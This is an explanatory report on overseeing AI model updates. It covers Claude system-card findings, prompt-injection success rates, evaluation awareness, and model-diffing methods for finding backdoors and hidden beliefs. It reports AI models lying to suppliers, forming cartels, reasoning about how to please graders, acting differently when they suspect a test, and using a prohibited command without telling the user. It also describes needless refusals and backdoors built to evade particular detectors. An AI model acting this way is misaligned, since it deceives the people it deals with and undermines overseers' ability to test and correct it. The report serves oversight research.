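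The better conduct came with much lower earnings. These are the final balances that Anthropic reports at two settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7. In one run, Opus 4.8 paid more than $9,000 for a supplier's "membership". It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Anthropic attributes Opus 4.8's lower earnings to these two weaknesses, which one would expect after removing training in business skills and in resisting adversaries.

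The removal probably doesn't explain the whole drop. At Max effort, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as it did at High, or as Opus 4.7 did at Max. It therefore filled its context (the text it can take into account at once) more often and condensed its record of events more than twice as many times. Andon Labs suspects it forgot things as a result. Opus 4.8 also left its machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run, and neither fault has an obvious link to adversaries. It ended with 27% less money than Opus 4.7 at High effort and 73% less at Max, so a tester who ran only the Max setting would probably overestimate how much removing the training hurt performance.

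### What is known about the cause

Anthropic explains the cause in a few sentences. It says that it monitors how different training environments affect alignment, but doesn't say what drew its attention to this one or when it found the problem. It must have found it before finishing Opus 4.8, but may have done so before or after releasing Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Andon Labs' earlier results could have prompted the search, but a test of that kind shows only that a model lies, not which part of its training is responsible.

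The cleanest way to find out is to compare two copies of a model that differ only in the business training. Anthropic doesn't report such an experiment. It may have run one, or it may have drawn its conclusion from the model's behavior during training or from a tool that traces behavior back to data. Comparing the released Opus 4.7 and 4.8 can't isolate the effect of the business training, because the models differ in many other ways. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview also misbehaved in Vending-Bench, so either they had similar training or the behavior has other causes as well. Anthropic's claim that the training "contributed" is compatible with both explanations.

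Anthropic doesn't describe the training itself, so it is hard to judge what someone reading the data could have known. If the training rewarded the model for lies, such as inventing a cheaper offer from a rival supplier, a reader would have found them in the transcripts. If the model instead learned dishonesty from hard but honest bargaining, a reader would have had to predict that effect, and people mostly failed at that kind of prediction in the study by Ye and colleagues. Someone who read only a summary would probably have approved the training, since resistance to fraud sounds like a safety feature. Anthropic also doesn't report how large the effect was or whether the model became dishonest outside business.

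### Attacks through hidden instructions

The removal may have had a second harmful effect. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides a malicious instruction in material an agent will process, such as an email or web page, hoping the agent will obey it. Anthropic tested both models against adaptive attackers, which refine their attacks based on the models' responses. The figures below are the percentages of attacks that succeeded when the models could reason before acting and had no extra safeguards.

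| Setting | What counts as a success | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (40 scenarios) | A single attempt works | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| Coding | At least one of 200 attempts works | 60.0% | 57.5% |
| Computer use (14 scenarios) | A single attempt works | 0.5% | 7.1% |
| Computer use | At least one of 200 attempts works | 7.1% | 50.0% |
| Browser use (129 scenarios) | A single attempt works | 40.0% | 31.5% |

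Opus 4.8 is much more vulnerable to attack than Opus 4.7 in computer use, where the model operates a desktop through its graphical interface. A persistent attacker succeeded in seven of the 14 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and in one against Opus 4.7. With Anthropic's safeguards on, the attacker succeeded in eight and two, respectively. These figures, which Anthropic reported, contradict the claim in its summary that the safeguards close the gap between the two models in practice. The safeguards do close the gap for browser use, where they cut successful attempts against Opus 4.8 to 0.5%.

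One commentator inferred that these losses had the same cause as the losses to scammers, because a model without training against adversarial agents should be easier to fool in both situations. This is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't make the connection, and it mentions another change that could explain part of the result. Opus 4.8 less often mistakes harmless content for an attack, and a less suspicious model will also tend to miss more real attacks.

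The improvement in browser use may not be real, which weakens it as evidence against a common cause. Professional attackers developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then tried the same attacks on the other models. A test like this favors any model the attackers didn't study. Anthropic points out a similar bias in a test it built from Opus 4.6's failures, which checks whether models invent the output of tools they don't have. For the same reason, if an overseer builds a test suite from the prior model's failures, almost any new checkpoint will look like an improvement.

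### Improvements and regressions side by side

For a broader comparison, Anthropic uses an automated behavioral audit. An investigator model puts the tested model into a simulated scenario and tries to draw out bad behavior. It can play the user, fake tool results, and rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model then scores the session on several dozen dimensions. For each tested model, two investigators each worked through about 1,300 scenario descriptions, for about 2,600 sessions in total.

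Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on most measures of honesty, and it was less willing to help with misuse or to take reckless actions. Narrower tests showed similar gains. In one, Anthropic asked the models about code it had deliberately made misleading. Opus 4.7 investigated too superficially and answered incorrectly 25% of the time, while Opus 4.8 made no such mistakes.

Opus 4.8 refused 95.1% of malicious requests in a coding tool, up from 91.2%, but refusals of malicious tasks that involved operating a computer fell from 89.3% to 81.7%. Anthropic attributes the drop to the new model being more willing to begin a task without considering whether it had a harmful purpose, for example when someone asked it to collect public data. A tester who combined all the harmful requests into one score could have missed this drop.

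Anthropic also read the training data, in a sense, since much of the data in reinforcement learning is the record of the model's own attempts at tasks. Opus 4.7 summarized several hundred thousand of these attempts and rated how surprising or concerning each was. Researchers then looked through the summaries and related transcripts. In about 0.1% of the attempts, Opus 4.8 reasoned about what would please a grader, even where this conflicted with the purpose of the task. For example, it guessed what a hidden test would check or wondered whether the task "might be a trap".

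People reading the training record had found the problem, but the behavioral tests hadn't shown any resulting increase in bad behavior. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview a draft of the assessment and access to internal discussions, and asked it for a review. Mythos Preview objected that no evaluation specifically tested for gaming of the training process, and Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements.

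Reading the model's attempts could not have revealed every case in which it was aware of a grader. Anthropic examined tens of thousands of attempts with a tool that translates a model's internal activations into short descriptions. In about 5% of them, the tool detected awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's own text had mentioned. Anthropic doesn't yet trust the tool to give precise rates, and a model can be aware of a grader without gaming it.

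### Telling tests from real use

A model that thinks about graders during training may also recognize tests after training, an ability called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves badly only when it thinks a situation is real, a tester can ask every relevant question and still not see the behavior.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8 as a research agent inside an AI company to see whether it would sabotage safety research. Anthropic reports that the model never did so on its own initiative. But when the institute asked it to tell real deployment data from synthetic reproductions of the same tasks, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. It could also reliably tell the institute's evaluations from real use.

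Those figures measure what a model can do when asked, not how often it considers the question unprompted. Opus 4.8 spontaneously mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.3% of the sabotage scenarios, up from 21.7% for Opus 4.7. In a second set of scenarios, which began with the sabotage already under way, the rate fell from 3.4% for Opus 4.7 to 1.2% for Opus 4.8.

Anthropic ran a similar check on its audit. At the end of a session, it asked Opus 4.8 how likely the session was to be a synthetic evaluation. The model easily distinguished fully simulated sessions from 89 real ones by Anthropic's staff. It had more trouble when the investigator had continued a real coding session with working tools in a sandbox. But these sessions were almost entirely genuine text, so the few artificial turns may have had little effect on its estimate.

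### How awareness distorts a comparison

Suppose a model recognizes a share a of the test items. It misbehaves at rate m on the items it recognizes and at rate u on those it takes for real use. The tester measures

M = a · m + (1 − a) · u,

but the overseer wants to know u, because real use will normally look real to the model. The invented numbers below show what happens if awareness changes between two checkpoints.

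| Model | Recognizes the test (a) | Misbehaves when it does (m) | Misbehaves when it doesn't (u) | Test result (M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior model | 20% | 2% | 10% | 8.4% |
| Checkpoint that is only more aware | 60% | 2% | 10% | 5.2% |
| Checkpoint that is more aware and worse | 60% | 2% | 14% | 6.8% |

The checkpoint that is only more aware of being tested seems to misbehave over a third less often than the prior model, although users would notice no difference. The other checkpoint also looks like an improvement, but would misbehave more often in deployment. Conversely, a checkpoint that recognized none of the tests and had the same m and u as the prior model would score 10%, and a tester would report a regression that hadn't happened.

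To estimate how much awareness of being tested affects behavior, Anthropic weakened the internal signals of that awareness in an early version of Opus 4.8. It subtracted the model's activations on prompts about ordinary conversation from those on prompts about being tested, which gave a steering vector like those in the research on subliminal learning. It made two more vectors the same way, one from prompts about monitoring and one from prompts about agents that behave differently when nobody is watching. It then suppressed each of the three vectors while the model went through 200 scenarios from the audit. The model mentioned being tested less often, and its misaligned behavior increased moderately. It cooperated more with misuse, deceived users more and left out more important facts.

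The increase suggests that u is higher than m for Opus 4.8. However, Anthropic also suppressed unrelated vectors, such as one for the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it. Suppressing these had similar but smaller effects, and one of them reduced mentions of testing about as much as the real vectors did. All the steering also lowered the quality of the model's output, so part of the increase may come from damage to the model. Awareness of being tested probably makes Opus 4.8 look somewhat better than it is, by an unknown amount.

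The formula limits how much awareness can explain. If m and u stay the same, the test result falls by the rise in a multiplied by u − m, and u − m can't exceed 100 percentage points. For awareness alone to explain the fall from 25% to zero wrong answers about misleading code, Opus 4.8's recognition rate on those test items would have to be at least 25 percentage points higher than Opus 4.7's. Nobody reports how often either model recognized them, but such a large jump seems unlikely. Awareness could much more easily explain small differences in audit scores.

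Awareness of being tested may also make a model look worse. Andon Labs notes that Opus 4.8 often realized it was in a simulation, and that a model can excuse misconduct if it thinks no real person is affected. At other times this awareness seemed to restrain it. Opus 4.8 turned down one cartel because it was "probably against the rules", and it also considered what punishments the simulation might contain. A tester therefore can't correct the results by assuming that the model behaves better in tests than in real use.

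A fairer comparison would use the same test items to measure both checkpoints' awareness of being tested, and would suppress the same signals in both to see whether they still behave differently. Tests that continue real sessions also help because they contain fewer signs that they are tests.

### Later models

By July 2026, some of the trends had reversed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the new model voiced suspicions of being tested less often than Opus 4.8, for unclear reasons. An overseer who counted only voiced suspicions would have recorded an improvement, but the decline doesn't establish that the model recognized fewer tests. Analyses of its internals again found awareness of graders that it didn't express. During internal use, a near-final version used a command that its instructions prohibited to fetch a web page, and didn't tell the user. Its activations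 suggested that it was considering how a grader would see this, although it wasn't in training at the time.

Opus 5 regained the resistance to hidden instructions. In the browser test without safeguards, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5. Anthropic also reports gains in coding and computer use. Reading the training record remained useful. After reviewing summaries of about 1.5 million training attempts, Anthropic's researchers found that Opus 5 sometimes stated a guess with confidence and described an analysis it had never performed.

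The dishonesty in business has proved harder to remove. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a partial relapse in Claude Fable 5, which the testers examined in June. It lied to a supplier about a cheaper offer from a competitor, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Twelve runs is a small sample, and Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. But it also tried to coordinate prices more than twice as often per email. This time the misconduct didn't bring record profits, as Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.7 at every level of effort.

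Opus 5 set a record, with an average final balance of $11,182. It fabricated bids from suppliers along the way, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Yet Anthropic calls the model its most aligned so far on the behavioral audit. The two results are compatible because the audit averages over about 1,600 scenario descriptions, so it gives little weight to any one situation, such as a competitive business with a single goal. The Opus 5 system card's table of contents lists neither Vending-Bench nor testing by Andon Labs. It is unclear whether Fable 5 or Opus 5 received the new version of the business training that Anthropic said in May it was working on.

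## Model diffing: looking for changes that no test was written for

A test suite can only include questions that someone has thought of. Model diffing tries to avoid this limit. The overseer gives the prior model and the checkpoint the same inputs, and a procedure reports whatever differs, without anyone deciding beforehand which behaviors to look at. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare this to version control, which shows programmers the lines that changed so they don't have to reread the whole program.

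Comparing two models is less clear-cut than comparing two versions of a program, where each line has either changed or it hasn't. An update can slightly shift nearly every probability in a model, so researchers have to pick out the shifts that amount to a change in behavior. They can look for these in the models' answers, in the token probabilities behind the answers, or in the activations inside the network.

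### Comparing answers

The simplest method requires only chat access to both models. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A language model read each pair of answers and listed how they differed. A program grouped similar differences, and a language model summed up each group in a sentence such as "Model A gives more harmful advice."

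They then checked each sentence on 500 new prompts. A judge model decided whether the behavior was stronger in one answer of each pair, and in which one. This gives two numbers:

frequency = pairs where the behavior differs / all pairs

accuracy = pairs where the predicted model shows it more / pairs where it differs

One test used a Qwen model that had become broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice. Without being set up to look for harm, the method reported that the trained model gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. This description had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 pairs. The method also reported that the trained model's answers were much shorter. They averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original model.

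Kempf and colleagues compared this with a method based on a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many "features", each active on few inputs and ideally with a recognizable meaning. The method runs both models' answers through a third model and lists the features whose frequency differs most. The autoencoder method did about as well on accuracy and frequency, but its descriptions were more superficial. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model reported that the newer one used tables to organize information, while the autoencoder method reported more "pipe (|) and hyphen (-) characters". Both were right, as tables had gone from 0.7% to 13.9% of answers, a change Google hadn't documented.

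The Gemini comparison is the closest to an overseer's situation, because nobody had planted a fault in either version. But the changes it found were harmless, so it is weaker evidence that the method would find a harmful one.

Both methods failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. Few of the 1,000 prompts could bring out the assumption, and even on those the model rarely showed it. Both methods instead reported that the model's answers had become shorter and worse, which was a real side effect of the training. An overseer doesn't have to name a behavior in advance, but can find it only if the prompts make it appear in the answers. A sample of ordinary chats would miss the persona that appeared only with an unusual answer format. Prompts in the style of the training data would help here too.

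### Too many differences

A language model asked to describe how two sets of answers differ will nearly always propose a difference. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues therefore added a statistical test in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026). For each group of related prompts, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes one difference. Another model then scores how well each of a set of new answers fits that proposal, without being told which model wrote the answer. They keep the proposal only if the scores separate the two models being compared by more than chance would explain, after correcting for the number of proposals tested.

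They tested this by giving one copy of a Gemini model a persona in its instructions and looking only at prompts unrelated to that persona. They tried 36 personas with four runs each, and in every run at least one surviving proposal described the persona. But a persona in the instructions is a strong change, and an update's side effects may be much fainter.

Each persona also produced an average of 34.6 surviving proposals out of a possible 35. An overseer given that list might think 35 things had changed when the changes had a single cause. Knowledge editing, which aims to change particular facts in a model, had the opposite problem. On one set of prompts, about 41 of 135 proposals survived, but the scores put a pair of answers, one from each model, in the right order only about 63% of the time. Many of those differences are real but too small to matter. An overseer needs to see the size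 of each difference and a few example answers, because passing the statistical test does little to show whether an update should be rejected.

### Comparing token probabilities

A change can be present in a model's probabilities long before it appears in an answer. *Diff Mining* uses this. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run both models over 1,000 ordinary web texts and look at the first 30 positions of each. At every position x, they compute for each token v

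Δᵥ(x) = ℓᵥ(x; updated model) − ℓᵥ(x; prior model),

where ℓ is the logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. They take the 100 tokens with the largest increase at that position, then rank all tokens by how often they made this top 100 over the 30,000 positions. Neither model has to write anything.

Web text about other subjects can reveal what a model was fine-tuned on. A model fine-tuned on documents about cake can give "cake" a higher score even in the middle of an unrelated article. This is plausibly because the training repeatedly rewards cake words and includes little other text that would push their scores back down. The word is still far too unlikely for the model to write, so the model's answers look the same as before. Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakens the signal, but *Diff Mining* still found the cake words when the mix had two parts ordinary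 text to one part cake text.

The method also works on subliminal learning. In a model that had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers, the token most often in the top 100 was "cats", at 11.7% of positions. Second was ";base", a fragment of computer code, with "kitten" and "kitty" close behind. The list would have given a tester who had never thought of asking about animals a reason to ask, but someone still has to judge which tokens are relevant.

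A harder case was a Llama model with 70 billion weights that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. Some teams of auditors had earlier failed to uncover such beliefs even after tens of hours of work. One pass of *Diff Mining* brought up tokens related to about a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matches the belief that recipes score better with chocolate in them, even where it doesn't belong. The choice of text mattered here too. Multilingual text brought up words for colors, which appear in a belief about Spanish answers, and math problems brought up "odds".

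The result is less impressive than it sounds, because Kocher and colleagues already had the list of beliefs when they matched the tokens. An overseer can't learn from "chocolate" what the model now does with chocolate, and would learn almost nothing from "math" or "Tech". The overseer can use the tokens to choose subjects for test questions. In a self-update, the overseer also has the training data and can usually use it to explain most of the tokens. The interesting tokens are the ones the overseer can't explain this way, such as "cats" after training on numbers.

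### Comparing activations

The third approach looks inside the network. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It learns a single dictionary of features, and each feature i has one vector for the prior model and another for the updated one, which describe how the feature appears in each model's activations. The relative size of the two vectors,

Rᵢ = |dᵢ(updated)| / (|dᵢ(updated)| + |dᵢ(prior)|),

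is about 0.5 if both models have the feature and close to 1 if only the updated model has it.

Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss small updates. They may use only a limited number of features at a time, and training rewards them for reconstructing the activations as accurately as possible. Features that both models use constantly help most with that, so a feature that a small update has changed rarely gets a place. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term that makes the dictionary account for the difference itself. If a and b are the activations of the prior and updated models, z the active features, and W the matrices that turn features back into activations, the added loss is

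|(b − a) − (W(updated) − W(prior)) z|².

Only features outside a reserved shared set may contribute to this term. To make the differences larger, each model also generates answers to general prompts, and each then processes both sets of answers.

The team tried this on ten fine-tuned models with known changes, including false beliefs, emergent misalignment and a subliminal preference for cats. They counted a success only if amplifying or suppressing a feature changed the behavior as expected. *Delta-Crosscoder* succeeded on all ten, while two older kinds of crosscoder succeeded on six and four. In one model trained on false facts about baking, a single feature accounted for most of the change. The original model had correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating to 450°F, but it endorsed the claim when the team amplified that feature.

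The cat preference was again the hardest case. The feature responded to cat words and to number patterns like those in the training data, but amplifying it on general prompts had weak and inconsistent effects. Routine use of the method would also take a lot of compute, because Kassem and colleagues trained each crosscoder on about 200 million tokens, and an overseer would need a new one for every update.

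### When the method produces the difference

A crosscoder is a trained network, and its training can make two models appear to differ where they don't. Kassem and colleagues checked for this by comparing two identical copies of a Llama model, and every feature in the part of the dictionary meant for differences stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This result is reassuring, but the test was easy because identical copies have identical activations on the same text. A copy that had received harmless training of the same size would have been a better control.

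Jiralerspong and Bricken ran a stricter test in an artificial setting where they knew the true differences between the models. Their version of the crosscoder, which reserves features for each model, found more of those differences but generally also reported more false ones. They argue that this is a good tradeoff in a safety audit, where missing a real difference is worse than raising a false alarm. It is a worse tradeoff for someone who must approve updates every day, because frequent false alarms will lead them to stop reading the alarms.

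*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends treating a feature as a hypothesis when it seems exclusive to one model. Finding a feature for "confessing previous faults" only in the updated model doesn't establish that the model uses it, or that the prior model lacks the ability. A convincing label is also weak evidence. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which people looked for a common pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a direction in the language model BERT. They found one in 80% of cases for BERT's own coordinates and 82% for random directions, but in only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences.

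Most of the successes also come from narrow fine-tunes that researchers built for the purpose, and these may be unusually easy to read. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the results depend strongly on how the researchers trained the model. In its tests on small Gemma models with planted quirks, a sparse-autoencoder comparison on 50 general prompts found little besides noise. Real updates usually mix many subjects, which probably makes them even harder to read.

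### Five backdoored models

In November 2026, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* compared several diffing methods on the same five backdoored models, all built from Qwen3.5-4B. The study added methods that subtract the prior model's weights from the updated model's, extract the main directions in which each layer's output has changed, and translate those directions into tokens. Every method produces a ranked list of words, and its score is the rank, out of 72,558, of a word that names the hidden behavior.

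The best weight method put such a word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers knew which word to look for, so this is not a detection rate. An overseer would have to notice "whale" without knowing to look for it, on a list where the next entries are "the" and "for".

The whale backdoor shows how each approach fails. When a certain string appears in the prompt, the model adds a remark about whales to its answer. The researchers also made three variants meant to hide the backdoor from particular methods. The table gives the best rank of any whale word.

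| Version of the backdoored model | Weights | Activations | Token probabilities (*Diff Mining*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Penalized for whale words on prompts without the trigger | 1 | 368 | Over 8,500 |
| Hidden units rearranged, with identical answers | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the matrices that read a layer's input trained | 261 | 1 | 1 |

*Diff Mining* and the activation method use ordinary text, so they miss a backdoor that leaves no trace there. The weight method depends on how the network stores a computation, so it misses a backdoor whose weights someone has rearranged. An overseer therefore needs both kinds of method. Rearranging the hidden units and penalizing particular words both take deliberate effort, but the failure in the last row can occur without an attacker, because LoRA settings that leave a layer's output matrices unchanged are an ordinary choice.

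The study also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts with normal answers. For one backdoor, which made a LoRA-trained model comply with harmful requests, the weight methods ranked refusal words just as high in the control. The methods had detected that the training dealt with refusals, which was true of both models. An overseer without the control would have mistaken this for detecting the backdoor. Between 20% and 50% of the training examples carried the backdoor, far more than a realistic attack would need, and the study didn't test the methods with fewer.

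### From a behavior back to the data

An overseer who finds a difference between two models still doesn't know which part of the data caused it. Murray and colleagues therefore paired SURF, the search program described earlier, with TURF, which traces a failure to patterns in the training data.

SURF stores the prompts that have produced the worst failures so far, each with a score from 0 to 100 and a list of its features, such as "restricts the answer to yes or no". A feature's weight is the sum of the scores of the stored prompts that have it, and the next round draws heavily weighted features more often. The team used this search to find that Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, could answer that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. All 75 prompts that the search returned for needless refusals caused them on Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, but only 1% did on Claude Opus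 4.5. These figures describe the search's best finds and don't measure how often users meet such refusals.

SURF examines one model at a time and needs a description of the failure, so it isn't strictly model diffing. An overseer can still run it on each model and compare the results. Testing both models on the prompts SURF found for the checkpoint would bias the comparison against the checkpoint, as with the browser attacks developed against Opus 4.7.

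TURF first has a language model list ten features of every prompt in the training data and ten of every response, and sorts the prompt features into 25,000 groups. Given a bad answer, it then

1. picks out the features of the answer that make it bad
2. finds the 1,000 most similar response features in the training data
3. counts which groups of prompt features accompany them
4. reports the group with the highest count that the failing prompt also belongs to.

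When Tulu 3 wrote unwanted code, TURF linked the behavior to formal vocabulary, which accompanied 831 of the 1,000 matches. When the model claimed that its developer, Ai2, had made other companies' models, TURF linked the claim to questions about who created an AI model. Only 220 of about 940,000 training prompts taught Tulu 3 its identity, and few people reading the data would have worried about them, because their answers were presumably all correct.

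A third case affected the model's test scores. In one of its math datasets, 23% of the prompts use the typesetting language LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the other math data, and 65% of the answers call a Python tool that Tulu 3 doesn't have. When LaTeX was added to other math problems without changing their content, the model tried to call the tool 50% more often. It made up the tool's output, and its accuracy fell. Later reinforcement learning on math didn't remove this behavior.

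TURF finds correlations, so the overseer still has to confirm the cause by retraining without the suspected examples or with examples that balance them. Murray and colleagues did this for the false denials of inventions. Retraining is practical for a self-update because the overseer has the whole file and the update is usually small. Inspecting the file is also much easier than an open-ended reading, because the reader now knows what to look for and roughly where.

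The method depends on the training data containing responses that resemble the failure. It would probably not help with a preference for owls learned from numbers, where no response mentions an owl, or with the questions about leftover chicken that led a model to approve of driving after drinking. The team also tested only single answers, not failures that develop over a long conversation.

### Would diffing have caught GPT-4o's flattery?

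Jiralerspong and Bricken write that model diffing "could have hypothetically flagged" the sycophancy in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. They offer this as motivation and don't test it. Their experiments compare open models such as Llama and Qwen, and outsiders don't have the GPT-4o checkpoints from before and after the update.

The claim is quite plausible for a comparison of answers, because ordinary chat prompts would have brought out the flattery, though not the Gemma model's assumption about its users. Kempf and colleagues did find that one of the two Gemini versions had a more conversational tone.

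The case for crosscoders, which Jiralerspong and Bricken themselves use, is weaker. They took a direction for sycophancy that another method had found in Llama, translated it through their crosscoder, and produced similar flattery in Qwen, so the crosscoder had captured enough to represent sycophancy. But the closest of its 131,072 features to that direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.38 (1 is a perfect match). Someone reading the features one by one might not have found one for flattery.

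Even a diff that detected the flattery would have listed it among changes in formatting, length and style, and someone would still have had to recognize it as a fault. "More supportive of the user's ideas" can look like an improvement, especially when users prefer it. But a diff could have given OpenAI's uneasy testers a description of the change, an estimate of how often it occurred and a page of examples, which would have been harder to overrule than their sense that something was wrong.

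## An agent that edits its own weights, and rules for accepting an update

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) describes an agent that changes its own weights without any training. The agent writes a few lines of code that overwrite part of its network, whereas SEAL's model writes sentences and an optimizer changes the weights. Because there are no training data to trace a fault back to, an overseer depends almost entirely on testing.

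The agent is Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. It acts in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as cooling a mug and putting it in a cabinet. It gives one command per step, has 50 steps to finish a task, and may write at most 512 tokens per step. If it is still reasoning when it reaches the token limit, it loses the step. In the final tests, the original model lost 46% of its steps this way.

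### One night's work

Fan and colleagues call each period in which the agent works on itself a night, and they report four. The agent kept only one edit, which it made on the second night. That night began with a record of 128 practice tasks, in which 1,366 of 4,418 steps had ended without an action. The agent found that its replies in all of those steps had stopped at exactly 512 tokens. The diagnosis was fairly easy because the opening message already included the number of replies that reached the limit, but not the cause.

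To find one, the agent reran steps at which it had been concise and steps at which it had run over, and compared its hidden states. The difference gave it a direction u, much like the steering vectors in earlier sections. It could then edit a weight matrix W with

W ← W + s · uuᵀW,

which multiplies the part of the layer's output along u by 1 + s and leaves the rest unchanged. At s = −1, the edit removes that part altogether.

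The agent can request a paired test of each edit from the framework, a program outside the model. The framework runs the edited and unedited copies on the same practice tasks with the same random seeds. It reports how much each measure changed and the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance. It labels any change within two standard errors of zero as noise.

The agent ran 13 of these tests. Removing the direction at the last layer had no measurable effect, and neither did an edit at layer 48. An edit at layer 16 made the replies slightly longer, so the agent reversed the sign and raised the strength. This was the first edit that clearly reduced the share of wasted steps, but on fresh practice tasks the effect was again within the noise. In a separate round, the agent compared four strengths and found that stronger edits made replies shorter. The strongest edit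 also worked on fresh tasks, but it made the agent repeat its actions more often. The agent settled on s = 10, which multiplies the component by eleven.

Five of the 13 tests clearly favored the edit, and none clearly favored rejecting it. Even if every edit had been useless, 13 independent tests would have shown at least one clear improvement about a quarter of the time. The framework therefore withholds 300 practice tasks from the agent and uses 256 of them for a single confirmation test at the end of the night. In that test, wasted steps fell by 6.3 points (standard error 1.1) and completed tasks rose by 3.9 points (standard error 2.1). Under its instructions, the agent could keep an edit only if the targeted failure clearly decreased and completed tasks did not clearly decrease, and it kept this one. The night's run took 7.7 hours on one graphics processor.

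Someone reading the update could have known exactly what changed in the weights, which isn't true of any fine-tuned model in this report. The edit changes one of the network's 1,184 tensors, and the code that writes it is three lines long. But the reader couldn't have predicted its effect. Even the agent, which had chosen the direction itself and seen several test results, used the wrong sign in its first edit at layer 16. A careful reader might have noticed, though, that the edit amplifies the component on every input, including inputs that don't concern a household task.

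### What the edit achieved

Fan and colleagues then compared the edited agent with the original on tasks that hadn't been used on any night, running each task with 48 new random seeds. The edited agent completed 45.2% of them and the original 41.6%, a gain of 3.6 points with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 5.2. In rooms that don't occur in the practice tasks, the gain was 4.4 points. Wasted steps fell by 6.4 points, almost exactly the drop measured in the confirmation.

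The edited agent did worse than the original on 29% of the tasks, but most of those declines are probably due to chance. In pairs of episodes with the same task and seed, 15.5% went from failure to success and 11.9% from success to failure, so results on a single task are very noisy even with 48 seeds. If the edit had improved every task by the same 3.6 points, roughly 27% of the tasks would still have scored lower.

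The gain is real but narrow. The edit reduced a failure caused by the 512-token limit, and an operator might have achieved as much by raising the limit, though replies would then be longer.

The agent made no lasting change on the other three nights. On the first, it typically compared copies on only 16 tasks, too few to distinguish an effect of a few points from chance. Fan and colleagues then required at least 64 tasks for short comparisons, so the loop got some human help between nights, although they describe it as free of human intervention. On the third night, the agent tried to improve its earlier edit but found no improvement. On the fourth, an edit seemed to increase the number of completed tasks in the practice tests, but the confirmation showed no gain, and the agent withdrew the edit as overfitted.

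Smaller models from the same family kept no edits. The 4B model ran 15 paired tests, 14 of which went clearly against its edit, and withdrew it. The 9B model edited two tensors but never submitted a test request. It wrote the request into a variable in its own code and then waited for results. When the model ran out of turns, the framework ran a confirmation, which the edit failed. The 2B model completed only 7.8% of its tasks, too few for a test to measure any change.

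Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability appears with scale. Their evidence is weak, because the 9B and 4B models had only one night each, and the 27B model also failed on three nights out of four. The smaller models also had less to repair, since the 9B model wasted 18.8% of its steps on the opening tasks, compared with 34.5% for the 27B model.

### Fourteen wins and six losses

An invented example shows why paired tests help and how much the verdict depends on the rule. Suppose the prior model solves 110 of 256 tasks and the edited model solves 118, a gain of 3.1 points. If the two models had worked on different sets of tasks, the standard error would be about 4.4 points and the gain would mean little. But they worked on the same tasks, so the overseer can set aside the 236 on which they agree. On the other 20, the edit newly solves w = 14 and breaks l = 6. With n tasks in total, the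 gain and its standard error are

gain = (w − l) / n

standard error = √(w + l − (w − l)²/n) / n.

The standard error is now only 1.7 points. The edit passes a rule of "more wins than losses" but fails one that requires a gain of two standard errors, about 3.5 points here.

A useless edit that flips 20 tasks at random passes the first rule about 41% of the time and the second about 2% of the time, but the second rule also rejects many good edits. In Fan and colleagues' confirmation, the gain in completed tasks was 3.9 points with a standard error of 2.1, so the two-standard-error rule would have rejected the one edit that their larger test later supported. With a standard error of that size, the rule would reject a true gain of 3.6 points about three times in five.

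Their agent could keep the edit because its rule relied on wasted steps, which are a much more sensitive measure because each task has up to 50 steps but only one outcome. But the rule is lenient about the outcome, since task completion only has to be "not clearly lower". An edit that truly lowered task completion by two points would pass that part of the rule about 85% of the time. Such losses could add up from night to night, like the forgetting in SEAL.

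### Rules in other systems

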